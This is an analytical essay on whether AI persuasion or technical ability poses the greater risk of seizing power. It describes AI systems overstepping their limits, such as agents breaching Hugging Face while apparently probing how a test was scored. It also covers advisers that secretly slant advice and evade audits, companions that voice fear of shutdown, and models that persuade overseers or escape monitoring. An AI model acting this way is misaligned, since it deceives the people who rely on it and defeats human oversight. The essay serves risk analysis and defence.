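Barnes doubts, on evolutionary grounds, that a short conversation with an untrusted stranger can easily change people's important decisions. Friends and partners influence people much more, but over years, and a human persuader has time for only a few such relationships. An AI can spend an hour every evening with each of a million people. It could therefore have great influence without unusual skill, if people wanted its company for that long.

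A mass following is also hard to hide. Journalists can join it, parents can complain about it, and a government can investigate the company that runs the AI. The company can retrain the model or switch it off, as OpenAI eventually did with GPT-4o despite users' protests. Followers would protect the AI only if their anger harmed the company or the government more than leaving the AI running would, or if some of them could run a copy elsewhere.

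### Becoming the adviser an institution depends on

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people picture AI persuasion wrongly when they think of a salesman. Believing the AI will usually be in people's own interest, because it will usually be right. The danger is that they won't notice the few occasions when something is off, or won't want to pursue it. An institution could become dependent in stages:

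1. The AI gives good advice on questions where the results soon become clear.
2. Officials reasonably start to trust it on questions where they can't check the answer.
3. Institutions that ignore such advice do worse than their competitors, and those that follow it stop employing people who could do the work without it.
4. The AI starts to slant some of the advice that nobody can check.

Suppose a health ministry asks an AI to forecast how much equipment its hospitals will need. The AI's forecasts are better than those of the ministry's analysts for three winters in a row, so the ministry doesn't replace the analysts when they retire. The ministry then asks the AI which supplier to choose, how to organise the hospitals and whether to let the AI place orders itself. The minister still makes every decision, but the AI writes the options, and no one left at the ministry knows enough to identify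 the ones it has left out.

This is probably the easiest route to start on, because the first three stages require no deception or exceptional charm. It also avoids the steep drop in persuasive effect that follows a single conversation, since officials ask the AI for advice every day. The AI doesn't need formal authority over the ministry as long as the officials who have it follow the AI's recommendations.

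The last stage is the doubtful one, because an adviser that slants its advice risks a valuable reputation, and the institution can make discovery more likely by checking its recommendations. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 recommendations a year and slants five. If auditors examine 50 at random and always recognise a slanted one, they have about a 23 per cent chance of catching at least one. If they examine 500, the chance rises to 97 per cent.

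Checking half of all recommendations would be expensive, and auditors might not recognise a slant. Some advice is about what will happen in twenty years, so it can't yet be checked against results. An AI might also predict which recommendations people will examine. Hackenburg and colleagues add that misaligned AI systems could influence the judgement of the people who audit them. Auditors could reduce that risk by working from the data and the recommendation, without seeing the system's explanation.

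A second AI can check far more than human auditors can, but it helps only if it doesn't share the adviser's faults. Two copies of one model might well make the same mistakes or have the same hidden aims. Using systems from competing developers would be safer, and so would keeping some staff who can still do the work. The quiz takers who caught Claude arguing for a wrong answer became less willing to follow it, so people learn from errors they notice, but an institution that has lost its experts will notice fewer errors.

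### Whether societies would push back

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports an objection to all these routes, which a friend of its author raised in conversation. The friend thought there was something like an efficient market for power. Many clever people already want power, so they have taken most of the easy opportunities, and anyone who starts to gain it quickly meets resistance. An attacker may suddenly take control of a secure computer system, but people notice strange events and change how they behave.

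The essay replies that this market has failed before. Revolutions are common, some political leaders have seized power during a crisis, and dictators have often kept it until they died. It adds that AI could cause such a crisis, for example through mass unemployment.

Most attempts to seize power fail, but a few succeed completely, so both sides have a point. The objection is stronger against an AI that acts openly and quickly than against an AI adviser that makes everyone around it better off, because people have little reason to resist such an adviser until late in the process.

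*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* gives a further reason to expect slow progress, suggesting that how fast someone gains power depends mainly on how much they already have, much as a fortune grows in proportion to its size. Someone who starts with a millionth of the power needed to dominate a country and doubles it every year will take about 20 years, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If they doubled it every three months, they would take five years. Institutions have a fair chance of noticing a rise that takes 20 years, but are less likely to notice one that takes five, which is about one parliamentary term.

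According to the essay, probably no one has made a truly sudden jump in individual power since humans began to allocate resources through ownership and office. It suggests that a mind sufficiently superior to everyone else's could do so, most likely through technology. The essay also offers an explanation for why people disagree about this. World leaders know how much depends on offices and accounts, so they may underestimate what a very intelligent outsider could do, while many people who worry about AI are self-taught outsiders and may overestimate it.

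A similar dispute followed Bostrom's book. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He pointed out that brains grew much more before humans appeared than in the final step to humans, yet the earlier growth brought no such gain in power. This is evidence against a smooth relation between intelligence and power, but it is less reassuring about what would follow the next step in intelligence, since the step to humans did bring a large gain in power.

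Speed also matters for defences against persuasion. Kokotajlo accepts that people have grown wise to older forms of propaganda, but he notes that persuasion software can learn continuously from everyone who uses it, while earlier propagandists got slow and unreliable signs of what worked. The public has to learn about a new technique from news reports and bad experiences.

Suspicion also makes it harder for honest people to persuade others. One remark Kokotajlo quotes at the start of his post describes a world in which taking arguments at face value is a security vulnerability. People there would ignore the argument and ask whether the speaker seemed to be on their side. A manipulative AI would find it harder to persuade them, but so would an honest scientist who had discovered what the AI was doing.

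Institutions might also cope with each incident and still become weaker. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden takeover by a very powerful AI with a series of smaller, connected disruptions that gradually cross critical thresholds. In the second pattern, which does not require any AI to seek control, a government might survive a faked scandal, a wave of fraud and a disputed election, but lose public trust each time. Its past success at adapting would then be a poor guide to how well it would handle the next shock.

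Some readers of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what a persuasive AI would do with power if it still needed humans to keep the electricity on. One thought such an AI might look much like a chief executive who convinces people to live by his values. Another replied that the AI would convince everyone that AI was now safe, encourage them to build robots that could run the economy without people, and only then take over. On this account, the AI relies on persuasion while it depends on humans, and its control becomes hard to reverse only when that dependence ends.

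### Persuasion for a company or a government

A persuasive AI could also concentrate power while doing exactly what its owners want. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) presents a debating program and warns of this risk, predicting that intelligence agencies, armed forces and governments will take a particular interest in such abilities. The program splits persuasion into planning, choosing evidence and rebutting objections. If someone connected these parts to personal profiles and a system that measures which messages work, the program would keep getting better at persuading people to do what its operator wanted. It could also fill online forums with well-sourced arguments and give a false impression of how many people agreed with them.

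Kokotajlo later described a scenario without impressive chatbots. AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper, because one censor with software can do the work of hundreds, and it doubles the effect of existing propaganda. He thought this would be dangerous because the ideologies with access to the best tools would spread at the expense of the others and become more dogmatic. He imagined all of this happening by 2026. Tadepalli looked for persuasion outside experiments and found nothing on that scale, although such a search might miss cheaper censorship.

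Groups could also use these tools on their own members. Kokotajlo thinks few people would ask a machine to change their values, but many might ask one to make them more faithful to what they already believe. Using them this way would make a movement more united and less able to correct its mistakes, even if it gained no new members.

Whether such uses concentrate power depends largely on who has access. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, contests that now depend on human motivation and skill could instead depend on access to the most powerful AI, so a campaign with better AI might beat rivals who have a stronger case. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* hoped that power would spread more evenly, because more people would compete for influence if AI made everyone persuasive. Another reader answered that the owners of the most expensive machinery could end up far more powerful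 than everyone else, who would be roughly equal.

The two readers may both be right. If two parties rent the same system, neither gains an advantage over the other, but both depend on the supplier. The supplier can raise the price, refuse a customer, or give one of them a slightly worse version, which that customer might never notice.

Barnes's observations about money suggest persuasive AI would have few suppliers. She put worldwide spending on digital advertising at roughly $400 billion in 2020 and guessed that propaganda costs tens of billions of dollars a year, so there are plenty of buyers. But rich buyers don't necessarily build the best systems. The pharmaceutical industry is enormous, yet an AI company, DeepMind, created AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. If the same happens with persuasion, political parties and advertisers will rent persuasive systems from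 a handful of AI developers.

Those developers would have interests of their own. Barnes imagined a pessimistic scenario in which companies threatened with regulation responded through the AI companions they had sold. The companions would tell millions of users that they were afraid of being modified or shut down. This would tempt a company because users already trust their companions, and because the company could say afterwards that the companions were only expressing themselves.

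Several things could limit this concentration of power. In the 2025 experiments, a small open-source model became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o once another model selected its replies, so a few companies may not be able to keep the ability to themselves. Competing suppliers have a reason to expose slanted advice from each other's models, and employees can leak evidence of it. But wide access also helps fraudsters and foreign propagandists. Most of these limits would be weak in an authoritarian state, where the government can direct the companies and silence anyone who leaks.

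### An honest AI that is persuasive and wrong

An AI might also persuade people of something false while trying to help them. This is most likely on questions where nobody can reliably recognise the right answer, such as how to weigh the interests of future generations or whether a computer program can suffer.

The problem starts with training. A developer who wants a model to become better at moral philosophy might ask it for arguments and have professional philosophers rate them. The model then learns to write what philosophers find convincing, which is not quite the same as what is true. Barnes made the general point that it is easy to ask people whether an explanation persuaded them, but finding out whether it was correct requires an expert who already knows the answer.

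This can go unnoticed. Suppose half of a model's arguments are sound, and philosophers approve 90 per cent of the sound ones and 30 per cent of the unsound ones. They approve 60 per cent overall, and three quarters of the arguments they approve are sound. Further training makes the unsound arguments more convincing, so that philosophers approve 80 per cent of them, but changes nothing else. Overall approval rises to 85 per cent, which looks like progress. But only 53 per cent of the approved arguments are now sound, compared with 50 per cent of all the arguments, so approval is almost worthless as evidence that an argument is sound.

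People often correct the philosophical mistakes they make without AI. An AI's mistake could last longer if most people consulted the same few systems and acted on the answer in ways that are hard to undo. For example, a government might write a mistaken principle into a constitution, or grant legal rights to billions of programs that feel nothing. Nobody would have an obvious reason to investigate, because the AI would have hidden nothing and most experts would agree with it.

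If every side has an equally capable AI, competition between their arguments may correct some errors, because the side with the truth should have an easier job. Kokotajlo thinks this is possible but unlikely, because he sees little sign that two decades of the internet have helped the truth to win. The comparison is weak because the internet mostly spread human arguments to more people and didn't give each side an equally skilled advocate. Developers could test the idea on questions whose answers they know, by checking whether judges choose the right side more often as both advocates improve.

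Another proposal is to train models to be accurate but bad at persuading people of errors. A developer would collect provably wrong arguments and penalise the model whenever human judges approved of one. This works only where someone can prove the error, but the main concern is questions where no one can. The model would have to generalise from the first kind of question to the second, and it might instead learn to appear unpersuasive only when it recognised that someone could check its answer.

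## Whether persuasion or technical ability is the larger risk

Existing AI systems have both persuasive and technical ability, so it is hard to tell how much each adds to the danger. The comparison is easier between two imagined systems with very uneven abilities. The persuader changes minds better than any human in text, speech and video, but is only as good as a typical professional at science, programming and computer security. The engineer is far better than the best human scientists and programmers, but argues about as well as an ordinary person. Each pursues a harmful goal, either its own or that of a criminal who controls it.

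### Two imagined systems

An AI that is skilled only at persuasion can hurt the people it talks to, for example by deepening someone's delusions or cheating them out of their savings, but it can do larger harm only if they act on its behalf. An AI with strong technical skills can break into computers, steal money and design better AI without convincing anyone.

Some technical harms still require human hands or laboratory equipment, so a technically skilled AI would need a human accomplice unless it could run a laboratory by itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines dangerous abilities and the safeguards they require, sets two levels for biological and chemical ability. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches the "Critical" level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous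 new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment.

An accomplice who already wants to kill people doesn't need persuading. If one person in a million would help with a mass killing, a system with 100 million users has about a hundred potential accomplices. A system that relies on persuasion, however, needs people with particular access or authority, such as a minister or a system administrator, and most of them have strong reasons to refuse.

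The engineer can also act faster. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Governments rarely pass a law that quickly. But a fraudster can talk someone into a payment within minutes, and a weapon may take months to build.

Hugging Face noticed the breach within days and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI, which was running the agents, took a week to find, on 20 July, that they had probably carried it out. An AI that relies on persuasion faces a different risk of discovery, because anyone it fails to convince can report it. The people it convinces are unlikely to do so, since they think they changed their minds for good reasons.

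Defences are easier to test and repair in software than in people. A company can attack a copy of its own system thousands of times overnight, fix the flaws it finds and install the fix on every machine. A ministry can't do this with its staff. It can send them fake scam messages, but it can't ethically spend six months trying to turn an official against her government, and whatever staff learn leaves with them when they change jobs. People do have the advantage of variety, since a trick that works on one official may fail on the next, whereas a single flaw can expose every computer that runs the same program. Diseases are harder to defend against than software attacks, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

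Some harm from either system would be permanent. In the 2026 experiments, most of the shift in people's opinions had disappeared after several months, but people can't always undo what they did in the meantime. A company can restore its computers from backups, but it can't make a stolen file secret again.

| Question | Persuader | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| What can it do without human help? | Very little | Intrusions, theft, AI research |
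| Whose cooperation does it need? | People with the right access or authority | Often nobody's, sometimes one willing criminal's |
| How fast can it act? | Minutes for a fraud, years for a government | Hours or days for an intrusion, longer for a weapon |
| Who might notice? | Anyone it fails to convince | Security staff, perhaps after the damage |
| Can people test and repair defences? | Slowly and incompletely | Quickly for software, slowly for diseases |
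| Is the harm reversible? | Opinions often recover, but some decisions are final | Computers often recover, but deaths and leaks are final |

A technically skilled AI seems more dangerous than a persuasive one over a few weeks, because it needs less help and leaves less time to respond. Over many years the comparison is less clear, because a persuasive AI could weaken the institutions that would have to correct the damage.

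### Persuading the people who oversee AI

People who think persuasion is the larger risk can point out that technical safeguards work only if someone decides to use them. At OpenAI, a group of leaders reviews test results and recommends safeguards. Top management can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI relies partly on what it calls "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind likewise accepts in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

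A system that could persuade these few people might get a model with dangerous technical abilities released, or have its own restrictions lifted. Persuasion could then defeat the protections against every other risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also takes seriously the possibility that AI systems will manipulate people to escape oversight.

However, technical ability can also defeat oversight. OpenAI warns that a model with a High level of hacking skill and the ability to act independently for long periods might get around the isolated test environments and monitoring that constrain it. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track all the other risks. If such a model could alter the data its overseers relied on, it wouldn't need to convince them that it was safe.

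OpenAI's overseers also work from written reports on tests and safeguards, so a model would usually have to influence them indirectly. This protects them somewhat from a model's charm, but the protection will weaken if AI systems write more of those reports.

Persuasion might matter most for AI systems that have no other route to power. Grace describes a world in which AI systems own no property, cannot vote, receive no pay and face general suspicion, but are very moving speakers whom nobody can stop from communicating. In this world, there is a constant risk that people will willingly give them power because the systems claim to be a suffering, oppressed minority. The main thing preventing this is that people widely understand that the systems want power for pointless ends.

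This scenario would be especially hard to manage if some AI systems really could suffer. People would then have good reason to take an AI's claims of suffering seriously. Ignoring every plea from a machine would prevent manipulation, but it would also mean ignoring real victims. Defending a bank's computers against a break-in poses no comparable dilemma.

### Harm without consent

The argument for ranking technical ability higher is that people can ignore a speech, but they can't choose whether to catch an engineered disease or lose electricity when someone attacks the grid. OpenAI estimates that wider access to the most dangerous new biological agents could cause millions of deaths, and that society would have few safeguards. In its worst case for hacking, a single actor causes a catastrophe by attacking military or industrial systems.

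If the engineer were much better than human AI researchers, it could also make up for its weakness in persuasion by building a more persuasive successor, perhaps by improving the training methods that already make models more persuasive. It would still need data on how people respond, which would slow it down. The persuader could recruit talented researchers, but they couldn't make discoveries that are beyond human ability.

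Technical skill can produce other abilities, which is the best reason to treat it as the more fundamental danger. Google DeepMind recommends its strongest security for models that can fully automate AI research. It argues that someone with such a model and enough computing power could soon reach abilities far beyond those needed for the weapons, hacking or manipulation it also guards against.

Recent incidents also support this ranking. The Hugging Face attack required neither a successful political campaign nor a trusted adviser. After OpenAI disclosed it, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that Astra, a different model from the one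 behind the attack, had reached the Critical level for computer security. By contrast, Tadepalli looked for AI persuasion outside experiments and found no sign of superhuman persuasion.

The comparison somewhat overstates the risk from technical ability relative to persuasion, because intrusions are easier to recognise. A company that finds an intruder in its network knows something is wrong, but an official who has received slanted advice for a year may never find out. The attack on Hugging Face also fell far short of a catastrophe. METR, which investigated it, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored. The attack shows that AI systems can cause technical harm that their developer did not intend, but not that they could defeat a well-prepared country.

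Defenders can use technical ability too. Grace argues that one should compare an AI system with humans using the best available AI tools, not with unaided humans. She imagines a future in which much better advertisements soon meet much better resistance, and virtual prosecutors and defence lawyers are equally brilliant, so most things stay as they were. Such a balance seems plausible for software, where both sides can search for the same flaws, but less so for biological weapons, because a defender has to protect millions of people from an attacker who needs to make only one agent.

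### Automated firms

Patel thinks neither persuasion nor technical ability explains most power. He expects firms run by AI to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, without any single system outwitting or charming the rest of the world.

A shipping company might replace its planners, accountants and salespeople with thousands of copies of one model. It could then offer lower prices and fewer delays, and customers would switch to it without anyone deceiving them or hacking their computers. Suppose such firms start with 1 per cent of an economy and double in size every two years, while all other firms stay the same size. After 14 years, the automated firms would be 128 times their original size and make up more than half of the economy.

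Patel supports his focus on groups by citing the economist Garett Jones, who found that IQ correlates only modestly with individual income but strongly with national outcomes. Patel attributes the difference to spillovers. People in a smarter society, he argues, save more, cooperate more and can build things together that none of them could build alone. The national correlation doesn't prove this, since wealth can also raise test scores by improving schooling and nutrition. But an organisation can be powerful even if none of its members could gain much power alone, and this broader point of Patel's doesn't depend on IQ data.

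Authority still matters in this account. The shipping company needs permission to operate, a bank willing to serve it and courts that enforce its contracts. A government could also require humans to make certain decisions, or tax the company's profits heavily. The owners, not the AI, would receive those profits. Grace similarly argues that AI workers may sell enormous amounts of useful work but gain little power, because the humans who own them receive the payment.

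Some readers might find this reassuring, because societies have long experience with large companies. Grace observes that the usual argument for an AI catastrophe seems to apply to corporations too, since they pursue goals, can do far more than any individual and don't share all of humanity's values. Yet people don't consider them a threat to human survival. One explanation she considers is that the humans who make up corporations can restrain them to some extent.

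An automated firm would largely lose that protection. Employees can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or go on strike, but a thousand copies of one model might all carry out the same harmful instruction. One reader of Patel's essay added that AI systems can copy themselves and transfer memories, so a single system is something like a collective. The reader also thought that AI systems can communicate far more easily with each other than with humans.

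Patel is probably right that economic competition could transfer a great deal of power without any manipulation or sabotage. If so, a society could prevent every AI scam and intrusion and still gradually lose control of its economy. Persuasion and technical ability would still matter, because automated firms would compete through both sales and technical work.

### Combining the two abilities

Persuasion and technical ability may be most dangerous together. OpenAI treats them as parts of one threat. It studies whether a model could carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, including successful social engineering (deceiving people to get access to a system) "when needed".

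Whether persuasion and technical ability multiply each other depends on the target. Suppose an attacker has a chance *p* of defeating a target's technical defences and an independent chance *q* of deceiving its staff. The attack succeeds with probability *pq* if it requires both, and with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) if either is enough.

| Attacker | *p* | *q* | Success if both are necessary | Success if either is enough |
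|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 90% | 10% | 9% | 91% |
| Persuader | 10% | 90% | 9% | 91% |
| System with both abilities | 90% | 90% | 81% | 99% |

The combined system is nine times as likely as either specialist to succeed against a target that requires both persuasion and technical ability. A power station might be such a target if its control computers have no internet connection, because the attacker would need both malicious software and someone to carry it inside. Adding the second ability makes little difference against a target with only one barrier, because a specialist would already succeed most of the time. Many ordinary targets are like this, since a criminal can get a password either by exploiting a flaw or by persuading someone to share it.

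Defenders can therefore gain a lot by making sure that neither deception nor intrusion is enough on its own. A bank might require both a secure login and approval from an employee who knows the customer. This would work well against the persuader or the engineer alone, but much less well against a system with both abilities.

Persuading the right person could also give an AI enormous technical reach. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* notes that AI companies' models now write code that runs almost everywhere. An AI that won over the head of such a company might be able to distribute spyware through that code and build an intelligence network comparable to the US National Security Agency's. This scenario skips several difficulties, since engineers would have to help or fail to notice, and customers could inspect the code. But it shows how persuasion could give a system technical opportunities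 it couldn't have created from outside.

One objection to ranking persuasion first, raised by readers of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, is that a purely persuasive AI would still need people to run the world for it. One reader imagined a system that couldn't solve robotics or the hardest problems in FrontierMath. The system would stop running if people stopped maintaining its computers, so it would have a strong reason not to kill everyone, and its followers could in principle withdraw their support.

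The objection is convincing about extinction but not about domination. Dictators have also depended on other people to grow food, run factories and fight wars. As the essay points out, Stalin got an atomic bomb without needing to be able to build one himself. Each person who keeps a dictator in power may be afraid to stop first, or may sincerely believe in him, so none of them has much control over him even though he needs them collectively.

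The imagined persuader, who is brilliant at persuasion but poor at technical work, is also becoming a less realistic example, because the leading companies are no longer building systems like that. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has solved the only one of FrontierMath's hardest problems that no AI had yet solved, so those problems no longer mark a limit on what AI can do. Robotics may remain an obstacle for longer.

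### How developers and regulators treat the risks

AI companies have not agreed on how seriously to take persuasion. OpenAI included it in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside computer security, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. In April 2025 the company removed it, although its recent models had reached a "medium" level of risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI now tracks biological and chemical ability, computer security, and AI self-improvement.

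To qualify for tracking, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
2. Evaluations can measure abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. The possible harm is severe.
4. The outcome is new, meaning that nobody could bring it about at the same scale or cost, or with the same resources, using tools from before advanced AI.
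5. The harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. It probably meets the one for severity. If someone persuaded the government of a $30 trillion economy to adopt a policy that lowered output by 1 per cent, the loss would be $300 billion in a year. Whether the risk is new is harder to judge, because propaganda is old but nobody could previously hold personal conversations with millions of people for a few cents each.

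Measurement is a more serious problem, because testing whether a model can change opinions about the pension age doesn't measure how likely it is to cause a war. The last criterion also seems to count against persuasion, because harm from changed opinions usually develops slowly and people can often correct it. But self-improvement qualified partly because its harm could be impossible to remedy, even though that harm would come through later abilities. The same reasoning would apply to persuasion that permanently weakened the people and institutions that correct mistakes.

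The criteria also don't explain why OpenAI didn't move persuasion to its new "Research Categories". These cover abilities, such as helping someone build a nuclear weapon, that fail the tracking criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas, and Fortune (2025) reported that other critics had also noticed the removal.

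OpenAI said many of the problems with AI persuasion required solutions across society, and that it would handle them through its usage rules, investigations of misuse and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. It also supported standards and laws for labelling AI-generated content. Labels can help people recognise a fake video, but they may do little to make a chatbot less persuasive. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on immigration, Claude was just as persuasive when it identified itself as AI.

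OpenAI updated its Model Spec in October 2026. The new version includes human agency among its five central values and calls for models to help users make their own decisions. The company acknowledged that its current models don't fully follow it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Such a standard can reduce manipulation by a model that follows it, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the model would be if it didn't.

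Five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework, and it kept the threshold in the April 2026 version. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

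For each threshold, Google DeepMind recommends a level of security against model theft, based on a scale from the research organisation RAND in which higher numbers mean stronger protection.

| Ability | Recommended security | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | 2+ | Some defences are hard to build, but the people who would benefit most are unlikely to be the most capable thieves |
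| Help with severe cyberattacks | 2+ | States may want the model, but automated defences and social adaptation can help |
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | Harm develops more slowly, and social defences are viable |
| Substantially faster AI research | 3 | Thieves could advance to more powerful models |
| Full automation of AI research | 4 | Thieves could quickly reach much greater abilities |

Manipulation has the same recommended security level as weapons and hacking. These levels reflect who might steal a model, how much difference theft would make and how much the security would slow innovation, so the company may not consider the three equally dangerous. Its statement that social defences are viable is more a judgement than established fact. In the British policy experiments, AI outperformed human persuaders even among participants who knew more about the issue.

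Google DeepMind (2026) studies manipulation by measuring how well a model changes people's minds and how readily it uses manipulative tactics, as Akbulut and colleagues did in their experiments. Its framework treats harmful manipulation as a form of misuse by people. A separate threshold for systems that might undermine human control concerns stealth and situational awareness, not skill at persuading overseers.

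OpenAI's formal risk assessments include manipulation again. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and other coordinated campaigns to distort public opinion. OpenAI still bases its own approach to the most serious risks on its Preparedness Framework, so the legal requirements are the most likely reason for the change.

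The new document still treats manipulation differently from the other three risks. OpenAI estimates how likely and severe those three are and sets tiers of ability for each, although most of the tiers for loss of control are exploratory. It has no tiers for manipulation and says its approach is still at an early stage. It prefers to monitor how people use its models after release, because it thinks tests before release are poorly suited to detecting problems such as influence campaigns.

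Monitoring is a sensible way to find people who run such campaigns through OpenAI's services. It can't detect someone who runs an open-source model on a private computer, and it would be unreliable if the company or an AI system that helped with monitoring were doing the manipulating. The document's definition of systemic risk is also easier to apply to attacks. It includes the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but an AI adviser that slants a government's decisions for ten years may never cause one identifiable incident.

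OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. At the same time, Axios reported changes to the company's safety practices, including stronger monitoring, earlier safeguards during development and more research into how models reason. None of the reported changes specifically concerns persuasion.
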